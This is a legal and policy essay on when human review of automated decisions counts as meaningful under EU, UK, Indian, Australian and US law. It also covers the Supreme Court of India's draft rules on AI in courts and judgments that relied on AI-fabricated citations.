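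The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22, so if an official genuinely reviews the recommendation, the family may lose its claim to learn how the system works. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It lets a person demand a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the decision. This right covers decisions that deployers base on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

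Article 86 gives her no right to a human decision or to have the decision changed. It also covers only systems classified as high-risk, so it doesn't apply if a vendor successfully argues that its product only prepares files. The vendor's claim that a human really decides could then deprive the family of both protections, by taking the decision out of Article 22 and the system out of Article 86.

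### How regulators recognise meaningful involvement

Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators revised in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so an office cannot avoid the article by hiring someone to click "approve". Similar British advice appears in LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's local authorities with the law firm Shoosmiths, which calls for review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent".

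In its 2025 guidance, the EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. This is stricter than the 2018 test, which an official with full authority could pass by reading every file, even without ever improving on the system. The EDPS also wants organisations to presume that a process is automated where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool.

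The presumption is a precaution, and does not settle whether a decision falls under Article 22. The EDPS says that its guidance offers no legal interpretation, and the EU institutions it supervises have a separate data protection law. Still, a court that wanted to know what real involvement looks like could find useful questions in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Among other things, the checklist asks whether:

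- the official's task description states that she may override the system;
- she has a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while she reviews;
- she can halt the whole system without risking reprisals;
- more than one person independently reviews decisions with legal effects;
- the organisation records and analyses every override;
- it tests her with planted errors, and has her decide some cases without the system's help.

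An outsider could verify most of these, so they are more useful than asking whether an official "considered" a file, which she can always claim to have done. The last item is the most informative, because a low override rate is ambiguous by itself. A high rate doesn't prove that the arrangement works either, because the EDPS considers a system that needs frequent correction unfit for use until it is fixed.

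The checklist gives no figure for the maximum workload, and the EDPS warns against using it as a formal test of compliance. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for people who design or carry out such reviews, also says that it is not a checklist and that the circumstances of each case are decisive. As with Article 14 of the AI Act, an office therefore cannot know in advance whether its reviews are good enough. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that oversight without such assessment could make things worse for the people affected.

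### Proposals to loosen the rule

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to replace the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with a list of situations in which organisations may make one. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Under the present wording, a customer can argue that a bank with loan officers does not need to let a machine decide alone.

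The EU had not adopted this change by mid-November 2026. On 17 November, Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, still described the changes to the GDPR as proposals. They belonged to the same package as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but lawmakers split off the AI part to postpone the AI Act's deadlines in time, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI update* (2026). The data protection part is moving more slowly. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only after its members agree their own position, The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

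The proposed rewrite of Article 22 may not survive the negotiations. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposed the change, reports that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped it. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions no change to Article 22 in its summary of the Council's October position, but this is only weak evidence that the full text contains none. Parliament could also still reopen the matter.

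The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow organisations to make significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards. The EU still prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, and the UK keeps that approach mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. Under safeguards similar to the EU's, people must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

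For most automated decisions, British law has moved human involvement from before the decision to after it. A bank no longer needs a contract, consent or a special law to refuse loans automatically, but it must have someone available when a customer complains. The customer therefore has to notice the mistake and pursue it.

The 2025 Act improves on Article 22 in one respect, by writing the test into the law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The government can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. That power could give offices the certainty they lack or let a minister declare that a brief check is enough.

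In September 2026, California banned firing decisions that AI makes alone, a narrower rule than Article 22. Such a ban protects workers only if a manager's signature isn't enough to satisfy it, so it also needs a test of meaningful human involvement.

### A reviewed cancellation and a signed one

Suppose a welfare office in the EU uses the ration-card system, and it again recommends cancelling the card of a family whose father shares a name with a lorry owner. In one version of the case, the official sees the lorry's registration number and has 20 minutes for the file. She calls the father, who says he has never owned a lorry, and the register shows a different date of birth for the owner. She rejects the recommendation, as she has rejected others before without trouble from her manager.

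Her review is meaningful under any of the regulators' tests, and would be even if she had checked the facts and mistakenly cancelled the card. The family would then probably have no claim under Article 22, because a human had taken a real part in the decision. It could use whatever ordinary appeal the country's law provides and, once the AI Act's rules for such systems apply, ask for an explanation under Article 86.

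In the other version, the official sees only the word "ineligible" and a score. She has 96 seconds, no way to look up the lorry and a manager who dislikes refusals, so she signs. The cancellation requires her signature, but she lacks the relevant data and has no real freedom to change the outcome. A court would have good grounds to call the decision solely automated, and the office would then need an exception to justify it. The office has no contract with the family, and the family's consent would mean little because they need the grain, so only a law that authorised automated cancellations and provided safeguards could make this one lawful.

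If there is such a law, the family can demand an explanation, tell someone about the namesake and have a person review the case. The reviewer must have more time and information than the official who signed, or they will only sign off on the same decision again. Without such a law, the cancellation was unlawful even if the lorry had belonged to the father.

The family cannot tell the two versions apart, because both produce a letter with an official's name at the bottom. The GDPR helps by requiring organisations to be able to show that they comply with its principles. An office that claims to review its cases should therefore be able to produce records of how long officials spent on each file, how often they refused a recommendation and how many planted errors they caught. A regulator has little reason to believe that officials reviewed the cases if the office has only their signatures.

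## Article 21 of the Indian Constitution and the demand for a fair procedure

Article 21 entitles people to a fair procedure before the state takes away their life or personal liberty, and some Indian lawyers argue that a procedure is fair only if a human makes the decision. No Indian court appears to have declared a constitutional right to a human decision. *Constitution Never Approved Algorithmic Governance* (Chaudhary, 2026) asks the courts or Parliament to recognise one, which implies that neither has. An Indian family that lost its ration card to a computer error would have to rely on rules of fair procedure that judges developed for human officials.

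### From any lawful procedure to a fair one

The framers of Article 21 chose "procedure established by law" instead of the American "due process of law" because they did not want Indian judges to review laws as freely as American judges did, as Mishra and Yadav explain in *The Right to Algorithmic Explanation as a Facet of Article 21* (2026). In the early twentieth century, the US Supreme Court had used due process to strike down minimum-wage laws and limits on working hours. B. N. Rau, constitutional adviser to the assembly that wrote India's Constitution, discussed due process with the American judge Felix Frankfurter, who thought it gave a few judges an undemocratic veto over legislation.

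Article 21's wording left people with little protection against an unfair law. In *A.K. Gopalan v. State of Madras* (1950), a communist leader held without trial challenged the law that authorised his detention. The Supreme Court held that "law" in Article 21 meant whatever the legislature had enacted, and that judges could not ask whether the procedure was reasonable. It also treated Article 21 as separate from Article 14, on equality, and Article 19, on freedoms such as speech and movement. On that view, a statute under which a computer cancelled ration cards would have satisfied Article 21 even if the computer made many mistakes.

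The Supreme Court abandoned this view in *Maneka Gandhi v. Union of India* (1978). The government had impounded a magazine editor's passport and refused to tell her why. The Court held that the procedure must be "right and just and fair", and that a law affecting life or liberty must also satisfy Articles 14 and 19. Mishra and Yadav infer that a procedure fails this standard if it keeps people from understanding why the state decided against them.

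However, *Maneka Gandhi* did not require a hearing before every decision. The Court left the passport order in place after the government promised to hear Gandhi. A later hearing may be enough for someone who wants to travel next year, but it does not make up for the time a family has gone without grain.

In *Francis Coralie Mullin* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the right to life under Article 21 includes living with dignity and having adequate nutrition, and in *Olga Tellis* (1985) it added the right to a livelihood. A family that depends on subsidised grain therefore has good grounds to invoke Article 21 when the state cancels its ration card.

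In *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), nine judges unanimously recognised a right to privacy. The state may interfere with it only under a law, for a legitimate aim, and in a way that is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but to justify comparing every household's tax, land and vehicle records, the welfare office would also have to show that no less intrusive check would work as well.

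Sharma, in *The Ghost in the Administrative Machine*, applies the same proportionality test to the choice of software, arguing that the state should not use a neural network that nobody can explain if a decision tree, a series of simple questions that anyone can follow, would do the job. This argument limits which software the state may use, but it does not give anyone a right to a human decision-maker, since a decision tree could cancel cards on its own. The Supreme Court has also applied proportionality to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, and in 2018 a majority upheld its use for welfare benefits. The test evidently does not rule out automated checks as such.

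### The one who hears must decide

Indian courts interpret the requirement of a fair procedure using natural justice, the common-law rules that require an unbiased decision-maker and a hearing. According to Joshi, in *Automated Administration*, a fair hearing generally includes notice, access to the evidence and a chance to answer it. In the ration case, the family would learn that the office believes the father owns a lorry, see the registration, and be able to show that the registered owner has a different date of birth. Joshi finds no general duty in Indian law to give reasons, but some decisions require them, partly so that a court can review the decision.

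The Supreme Court of India established the rule that whoever hears a case must also decide it in *Gullapalli Nageswara Rao And Others vs Andhra Pradesh State Road Transport Corporation* (1958). The state had planned to take over bus routes in Krishna district, and 138 people objected. The head of the department in charge of transport held a hearing on 26 December 1957, at which lawyers represented 88 of the objectors. The Chief Minister then received the record of the hearing and approved the scheme.

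The Supreme Court quashed the approval by three votes to two. It found bias because the official who held the hearing ran the department that wanted the routes. It also objected that the Chief Minister had decided without hearing anyone. Justice Subba Rao wrote for the majority, "If one person hears and another decides, then personal hearing becomes an empty formality". A personal hearing lets the decision-maker watch the witnesses and clear up doubts, and it lets the parties try to persuade the decision-maker.

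The rule applies only where a law provides for a personal hearing, and many decisions about benefits may not come with one. The two dissenting judges thought that the state was making an administrative choice about public transport rather than judging a dispute, so the Chief Minister could leave the hearing to someone else. That distinction has mattered less since *A.K. Kraipak v. Union of India* extended fair-hearing principles to administrative decisions. The rule is also easy to satisfy. When the Chief Minister heard objections to the nationalisation himself, the Supreme Court of India (1959) found no violation of natural justice.

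A welfare office could break the rule without noticing. Suppose a clerk takes the father's call and types "disputes vehicle" into a box, and the system then recalculates the score and cancels the card. The clerk heard the father's explanation, but the system made the decision from a two-word summary of it. If the law entitled the family to a personal hearing, *Gullapalli* would be a strong argument against this. It would be a weaker argument against a system that received the father's whole explanation before deciding, and the judges in 1958 had no reason to consider whether that could count as a hearing.

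Indian courts also require application of mind, which means that the authorised official must actually consider the case before deciding it. A related rule forbids her to give up her discretion, for instance by obeying another body or following a procedure that keeps her from considering the merits. Joshi argues that a system that makes and carries out a decision by itself clearly breaks this rule. An official's signature does not satisfy it either if she has simply adopted the system's answer. The official with 96 seconds for each file would be open to this objection even though she is in the loop.

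### The argument for a human decision

These rules support a constitutional argument that a human must decide whether the family loses its card:

1. Cancelling the card takes away something that Article 21 protects.
2. The state may take it away only by a fair, just and reasonable procedure.
3. A procedure is fair only if whoever decides hears the family, gives reasons and applies a mind to the case.
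4. Only a human can do these things.
5. Therefore, a human must decide.

The first premise is fairly secure for food but less so for loans from private companies. Mishra and Yadav want to bring these loans under Article 21 too, arguing that licensed lenders perform a public function. A licence does not ordinarily make a company part of the state, though, so a court might well disagree. The second premise has been settled law since *Maneka Gandhi*. The third is broadly right, but a hearing can sometimes come after the decision, and the law does not always require reasons.

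The fourth premise is the weakest, although it holds for many of the machines that governments use. A program that only compares names cannot take in the father's explanation that another man has the same name, so the match would stay the same. But a system built on a language model could read his letter, ask for his date of birth, check it against the register and withdraw its recommendation. This would provide two of the benefits of a personal hearing recognised in *Gullapalli*, because the system would have cleared up a doubt and the father would have changed its answer. It might be worse than an official at judging a witness's demeanour, although people are not very good at that either.

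Chaudhary replies that machine-learning systems classify cases and do not reason in a way that a court can question, and that their operators may not know why a system produced a particular result. This objection is serious for an unexplained score but weaker for a simple rule-based program, which can report exactly which record led to the cancellation, perhaps more reliably than an official who has forgotten the file. A language model can write fluent reasons that played no part in producing its answer. Officials can also invent reasons afterwards, but a court can order an official to explain herself and compare her explanation with the file.

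If "applying a mind" means conscious thought, probably no current machine can do it, but excluding machines on that ground assumes, without argument, that fairness requires consciousness. A machine might be able to do it if the phrase means considering the facts of the particular case and being ready to depart from the usual answer. Indian courts developed the requirement to stop officials from obeying someone else's orders or signing decisions without reading them. That purpose fits the second meaning better, although the judges took for granted that the decision-maker would be a person.

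The argument works better with a narrower fourth premise, which is that the state has not shown that its system can hear the family, give its true reasons and consider the case on its merits. It would follow that a human must decide until the state has shown this. This right to a human decision could disappear as systems improve, and Chaudhary wants a more lasting one. But it is more demanding in one respect, because an official who signs without looking fails the same three requirements as the name-matching program.

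A simpler argument relies on the law that governs ration cards. If that law gives an official the power to cancel a card, she may not hand that power to software without legal authority. This could require a human decision in many cases today, but a legislature can change the law. In Australia, a statute on business names allows computer programs to make decisions that count as the agency's own. If an Indian legislature did the same for ration cards, the family would have to show that the new procedure was unfair under Article 21.

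### Whether a decision needs a mind

The Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen when a court insists on a mental process. Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. According to the letter, the office would accept A$839,115.43, and this sum included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, which lent him money, and he paid on time. In 2016 the tax office decided to cancel only a small part of the interest.

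Pintarich argued that the tax office had already cancelled the rest of the interest in its letter. The court disagreed by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there had been no decision to cancel it, even though the letter seemed to promise this.

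The majority accepted that this might appear unfair but expected such cases to be rare. It also said its test was a general statement that might not fit every issue. Australia's High Court refused to hear an appeal because it saw too little prospect of success, according to *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018).

Justice Kerr dissented. He observed that government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and argued that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what an official had been thinking. He doubted that such cases would remain rare as officials relied more on automation.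 *Deliberation and automation*, a later article on the case, also argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of "decision".

In *Pintarich*, the rule that a decision requires someone to consider the matter worked against the citizen, because it let the tax office go back on a letter that he and his bank had relied on. The same rule could have odd results in the ration case. If a system cancelled the card without anyone considering the matter, the family could argue that there had been no decision and that it still had its card. But if a system restored the card by mistake, the office could use the same argument to take it away again. The family might also have trouble challenging a cancellation in court if judges could review only "decisions".

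Kerr's approach would suit the family better. A court could treat the cancellation as a decision the office must answer for, and then ask whether the procedure was fair. If nobody had applied their mind to the case, that would be a reason to quash the decision rather than to deny that it existed. Indian courts already use the requirement to apply one's mind this way when they set aside orders that an official signed without thinking.

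### Weighing the risk of error

American law has a test that does not depend on whether the decision-maker has a mind. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped a man's disability benefits without first giving him an oral hearing. The US Supreme Court weighed three things:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure would take it away by mistake, and how much further safeguards would probably reduce that risk;
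- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The Court held that the government could stop Eldridge's payments before giving him a hearing. The decision to stop them depended largely on medical reports, and he would receive the missed payments if he won. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before the state stopped welfare payments. It distinguished Eldridge's case on the ground that people on welfare may have nothing else to live on. A family that depends on rations is in much the same position as the people in *Goldberg*, so the first factor weighs heavily in its favour.

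The second factor could favour a machine. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 cards cancelled, officials working alone cancel 60 by mistake and a system working alone cancels 40. If the office must choose between the two, *Mathews* gives it a reason to choose the system. The government's interest may also favour the system, because it is probably cheaper.

The comparison changes if an official has to approve each of the system's recommendations. She can only stop cancellations, so she cannot add to the 40 mistakes. If she catches half of them, 20 more families keep their grain. At 20 minutes a file, the 1,000 files take her about 333 hours, or about 17 hours for each family she helps. A court could easily find that 17 hours of an official's time is worth less than a family's food. It might decide differently if she caught only one mistake in those 333 hours. She would also stop some correct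 cancellations, which would cost the government money but would not take food from anyone entitled to it.

Requiring an official's approval could leave more families without grain if the office relied on her to catch mistakes and so set the system to flag more households. Suppose a stricter system, working without her, would wrongly cancel 40 families' ration cards, while the looser one would wrongly recommend cancelling 100. Even if she caught half of those errors, 50 families would wrongly lose their cards. A court would have to compare the two arrangements as the office would actually run them.

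*Mathews* concerns the risk of mistakes across cases in general, so a family's wish to have a human decide counts for little unless the human makes mistakes less likely. Mishra and Yadav, by contrast, read *Maneka Gandhi* to mean that a procedure people cannot understand is unfair even when it reaches the right result. Indian courts may follow that reading, but they would find it hard to avoid some weighing, because *Puttaswamy* requires proportionality and the majority in *Gullapalli* accepted that natural justice varies with the law and the body that decides. A human check that catches many mistakes has strong support on either view, but defenders of a check that catches none need a reason other than accuracy, such as the moral value of receiving reasons from a person.

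### What Indian cases show

The most famous Indian case of exclusion from rations is that of Santoshi Kumari, an eleven-year-old girl who died in Jharkhand's Simdega district in September 2017. Chaudhary writes that she starved after her family lost its ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. State officials attributed her death to malaria, which her family disputed. A family can have a right to notice and a hearing before it loses its card, whether or not the loss leads to a death.

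Chaudhary emphasises that no official approved the cancellation in the usual sense. But someone must have chosen the rule that unlinked cards would lapse. Reviewing each card would have helped the family only if the reviewer had the power to depart from that rule. An official with orders to cancel every unlinked card would have cancelled the family's card too, and might have felt that she had applied her mind to it.

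Aadhaar also excludes people at the ration shop when a machine fails to match their fingerprints. Chaudhary reports that the government acknowledged before the Supreme Court failure rates that would put millions of people across India at risk of wrongly losing benefits. Letting shopkeepers accept another form of identification would help someone whose fingerprints have worn away more than requiring a formal human decision on every purchase.

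Telangana runs checks much like those in the invented ration case, using its Samagra Vedika system to combine records from different government departments and judge who is eligible for welfare. Joshi describes a court challenge to another use of data matching in the state. From 2015, India's Election Commission compared voter rolls with Aadhaar data to remove duplicate entries. The petitioner claimed that the software had led to almost 2.7 million voters in Telangana and 1.9 million in Andhra Pradesh being removed from the rolls, in violation of the legal procedure.

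These figures are allegations, not findings by the court. Joshi concludes from the numbers and the timeline that officials could not have exercised any meaningful discretion. At ten minutes a voter, 2.7 million deletions would take 450,000 hours, or more than 200 officials working full time for a year. Calculations like this could help a court decide whether anyone had applied their mind to the deletions, because the result does not depend on officials' later accounts of their thinking.

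The clearest ruling on officials who rely on AI concerns tax. Under India's faceless assessment scheme, introduced in 2019, taxpayers never meet the officials they deal with. The law provides for one algorithm to allocate cases and another to examine draft orders, which is meant to reduce discretion. Joshi reports that several taxpayers went to court because the authorities had completed their assessments without a personal hearing.

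In *KMG Wires (P.) Ltd. v. National Faceless Assessment Centre* (2025), a company challenged one of these assessments in the Bombay High Court. The officer had disallowed some of its purchases on the ground that a supplier had not answered a notice, but ITAT Online's *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC* records that the supplier had sent a detailed reply with supporting documents. The officer had also cited three rulings that the judges said "do not exist at all" (quoted in Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer*).

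The court quashed the assessment, even though a human had made it, and sent the matter back to the officer. According to ThePrint's *HC quashes I-T assessment order, flags non-existent AI-generated case laws*, the judges said that officials with quasi-judicial powers should not rely blindly on AI and must cross-check what it produces. The ruling lets officials keep using AI if they check the results, and the court did not have to consider a system that decided alone. The court might have quashed the assessment even if no AI had been used, because the officer had ignored the supplier's reply.

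*Citizenship at the Altar of Algorithms* (Iram and Hannan, 2026) cites another Bombay case, *TPL HGIEPL Joint Venture v. Union of India*, and quotes the High Court as saying that natural justice is too valuable to sacrifice "at the altar of AI expediency". That remark supports a demand for fair procedure but does not settle who must decide, and a single sentence is too little to establish a constitutional right. The Supreme Court's 2026 draft rules on AI in courts would not give a family such a right against a welfare office either.

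Iram and Hannan mainly discuss a tool that the Chief Minister of Maharashtra announced for identifying illegal immigrants from Bangladesh and the Rohingya communities by their speech. They object that dialects do not follow national borders. Many Indians in Assam's Barak Valley, for example, speak Sylheti, as do people across the border in Bangladesh. A human listener would have the same difficulty as the software, so an official's approval would do little to make the procedure fair if she relied on the same evidence. She would need documents or witnesses, and the person whose citizenship was in doubt would need a chance to answer.

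### What the 2023 data protection Act leaves out

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 does not give an Indian family the protection that the case law leaves uncertain. The Act has no equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, so it gives people no right to avoid a solely automated decision. Mishra and Yadav add that it gives no right to an explanation of such a decision. An office could therefore comply with the Act and still cancel a family's card automatically without telling them which record led to the cancellation.

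The Act is particularly weak on welfare. Section 7(b) lets the state process personal data without consent to provide subsidies, benefits and services. Sharma argues that this exempts some of the most important automated systems from the Act's rules on informing people. Section 12 gives people a right to have their personal data corrected, but it refers to data that a person has consented to share, so it may not cover records that the state uses under section 7(b). Even if it does, the family would struggle to ask for a correction without knowing that the mistake concerns a lorry.

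Sharma points to a 2025 bill on gig workers in the state of Karnataka that would require platforms to disclose the main parameters their systems use to assign work and calculate earnings. A delivery rider could then find out more about how an app sets his pay than a pensioner could about why a government system stopped her pension.

Chaudhary's proposed right would cover more than who signs the decision. A human would review the case before the state withdrew a benefit. The family would learn in plain language what kinds of factors the system had used, and could contest the result before it took effect. This timing matters most for rations, because the family would keep its grain while the office looked into the lorry. Independent auditors would also examine important public systems and publish their findings.

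Sharma proposes that courts act without waiting for Parliament. Every important system would have a named officer with the power to override it, who would have to justify the decision in court. Once a family had shown that the state had denied it a benefit without explanation, the court would presume the decision was arbitrary unless the state proved otherwise. This shift might help the family more than a right to an official's signature, because the office already has the lorry's registration and the owner's date of birth and would have to produce them.

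## Why courts reserve judgment to human judges

On 3 June 2026, the AI Committee of the Supreme Court of India published draft regulations under which AI could advise a judge but never decide a case. This rule would be stricter than any that India's courts have imposed on a welfare office. The regulations would cover every court in the country, as well as tribunals and any statutory commissions that decide disputes. The full text accompanies the Court's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), which gave the public until 15 July to respond.

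### What the draft reserves to judges

Regulation 4 makes AI "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority". A system may only assist, and only judicial officers may settle questions of law, fact and justice. The draft defines "human-in-the-loop" as a process in which a human must review, supervise and verify the system's output, and must keep the final decision and the responsibility for it at all times. This is stricter than the usual meaning, because someone who approves every file unread would not qualify.

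Under regulation 8, an officer who decides with AI's help is solely accountable for the decision. She cannot excuse an obviously wrong or illegal decision by citing the system's output, the fact that nobody can explain how the system works, or a hallucination (false material that AI presents as fact). Any output is advisory, and she must take reasonable care to check it before using it.

Regulation 12 adjusts the safeguards to the risk. It requires a human in the loop and independent oversight where a use of AI poses a higher risk to someone's liberty or rights or to the integrity of a judgment, which implies that humans may do less elsewhere. The draft lets AI prepare the list of cases for hearing and set priorities among them. Once a court's AI Secretariat has certified an administrative tool as reliable, officers need not verify each output. But the order of the list can matter a great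 deal to someone in jail awaiting a bail hearing. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) points out that an algorithm cannot check on its own whether a petition really concerns personal liberty.

Regulation 20 lists prohibited uses, which no authority may relax. Among other things, courts may not:

- reach a judgment, order or finding through algorithmic decision-making alone, or solely on the basis of AI-generated material;
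- let a system adjudicate or pass sentence without a human in the loop;
- use AI to score someone's risk of fleeing or reoffending, eligibility for bail, or credibility as a witness;
- use an undisclosed or unexplainable system where it may materially affect someone's rights or liberty.

The last prohibition may go further than the committee intended. A language model cannot reliably explain how it reached an answer, and a list of precedents can affect who wins. On a strict reading, courts could hardly use language models for legal research, although the draft permits AI for research and mentions research as something language models do.

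### Judgments that cited invented cases

A trial court in Andhra Pradesh appointed a lawyer to report on the physical features of a disputed property. Gummadi Usha Rani and the other defendants objected to the report. In August 2025, the judge rejected their objections in an order that relied on four earlier judgments, none of which existed. The Supreme Court of India's *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026) reproduces the four citations.

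Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won't Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound* reports that the trial judge admitted the citations came from an AI tool and claimed to have used them in good faith. The High Court told judges to verify such material but let the order stand because the judge had stated and applied the law correctly. On 27 February 2026, the Supreme Court declared that basing a decision on fake judgments was misconduct rather than an error, and told the trial court not to proceed on the report while the case was pending.

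The second case, the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), concerned Essel Infraprojects, a company that had guaranteed another firm's loan. The bank claimed a default of ₹87.43 crore, or about 874 million rupees. In August 2024, the National Company Law Tribunal opened insolvency proceedings against Essel, and an appeal tribunal upheld the order a year later.

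The first tribunal had cited six precedents in rejecting Essel's objections. According to the Indian Express' *AI hallucinated judgments*, three did not exist, two were real judgments with invented passages, and the reference for the sixth led to a different case. The tribunal used them to support its answers to Essel's main arguments. For instance, it rejected Essel's claim that a court-approved restructuring in 2014 had moved its liabilities elsewhere, partly by citing a judgment that did not exist. Outlook India reports that the bank said it had cited none of the six, so they probably came from the tribunal's own research.

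On 2 July 2026, the Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' orders. It held that such a decision is "no decision in the eyes of the law" and must be set aside if even "an iota" of fake material enters it, according to Business Standard's *SC tears into AI-hallucinated judgments, sets aside NCLT insolvency order*. The judges took no view on who should win and asked the tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks, according to SCC Times' *Supreme Court on AI hallucinated judgments and fake citations* (2026).

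The Essel judgment came a month after the draft regulations, although Outlook India calls the case their immediate trigger. The Gummadi order came before the draft. Both cases and the draft involved Justice P. S. Narasimha, who heads the AI Committee and sat on both benches.

In its Essel judgment, the Supreme Court of India insisted on "total and absolute control over adjudication", with a human in the loop at every stage. Humans had formally been in the loop throughout. A judge signed the order in the Gummadi case, and two tribunals approved the one against Essel, but nobody looked up the precedents. In a November 2026 speech reported in Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges*, former Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud said that a citation to a nonexistent report "can be caught in 30 seconds", but that a real judgment with an invented paragraph will pass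 every casual check. In the Essel case, looking up the references would have exposed four of the six precedents, but catching the other two required searching the judgments for the quoted words.

The High Court and the Supreme Court disagreed in the Gummadi case about whether a correct result can make up for a defective process. If the trial judge applied the settled law, a new hearing may give the defendants the same result later. But if appeal courts ask only whether the result was right, judges have less reason to check their sources, and the Essel case shows that an appeal tribunal can miss the problem too. So even someone who cares only about results across many cases has a reason to prefer the Supreme Court's rule.

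The "iota" standard is harder to defend. It would require setting aside a judgment that cited nine real precedents and one fake that made no difference, and parties who had done nothing wrong would pay for another hearing. The bank was back before the tribunal 22 months after it had won there. A court could instead set aside a judgment only if the fake material supported a point that mattered. Essel would still have won its appeal under that rule, but appeal judges would have to decide in each case which points mattered.

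### Permission not to check

An exception in Regulation 8 could let the same thing happen again, because it allows the responsible officer to skip verification if she records her reasons in writing. The draft does not limit those reasons, so a judge might simply cite her workload. Chandrachud put the average district judge's load at about 2,200 cases. A judge with that load who sat for five hours a day, 240 days a year, would have about 33 minutes a year for each case, including the hearing and the judgment, and properly checking six precedents could take all of that time.

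Regulation 20 limits the exception because it requires judges to independently evaluate any AI output on an adjudicative question, and no officer can waive that requirement. After the Essel judgment, a judge's order would not stand if one of the precedents an AI listed for her turned out to be fake, whatever reasons she had recorded and even if she argued that the list was only research. The parties could still lose months before anyone noticed the fake.

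Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R (2026), in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations*, want the regulations to state the limited grounds on which an officer may skip the check. Supreme Court Observer says the draft gives little guidance on what "reasonable care" means. One sensible limit would be to allow the exception only for tasks where a mistake could not affect anyone's rights, such as suggesting headings for a long order, so officers would always have to check legal research.

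### What "alone" leaves open

Regulation 20 forbids a court to reach an outcome through an algorithm "alone" or "solely" on AI-generated material. Suppose a judge asks a system for a draft judgment, corrects two sentences and signs it. She has added something of her own, so the prohibition might not apply. The draft regulations define algorithmic decision-making to cover any use of an algorithm's output, "in whole or in part", to inform, recommend or arrive at a decision. Almost every judgment written with AI's help would fit that definition, so whether the prohibition applies depends on what "alone" and "solely" mean.

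The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in SCHUFA, where it treated a credit score as a decision because lenders drew strongly on it. An Indian court could partly reach the same result through the rest of regulation 20, which makes the human judge the "determinative authority" and requires her evaluation to be independent. But a party would struggle to prove that her evaluation wasn't independent. Although the draft makes courts declare their use of AI, a declaration that the judge used a drafting tool would not show how closely she followed it. Requiring her to write down her provisional view before she opens the system's answer would help, though she might not have the time.

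Someone harmed by a prohibited use of an AI system may apply to the court that used it, which could mean asking a judge to rule on her own conduct. They can still file an ordinary appeal, but an appeal court sees only the finished judgment.

In 2025, Kerala's High Court adopted a simpler and stricter policy that forbids judges in the state's district courts to use AI to arrive at any finding, order or judgment. A judge who does so cannot defend herself by saying that she also thought about the case. This avoids arguments over "alone", but a court would find it just as hard to discover what a judge had asked a chatbot in her office.

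AI can also influence a finding through the evidence. The Kerala High Court has required all trial courts in the state to record witnesses' depositions with speech-to-text software since 1 November 2025, according to the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran (2026). If the software drops the word "not" from an answer and nobody notices, the judge will still make the finding herself, but on false evidence. Reserving findings to judges therefore protects litigants only if someone checks the transcript.

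In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld a six-year prison sentence even though the trial judge had referred to the defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis objected that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret, and that a score based on data about groups violated his right to an individual sentence. The court held that a judge may consider the score as one factor, but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings about the tool's limits. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, but that is difficult to test, perhaps even for the judge.

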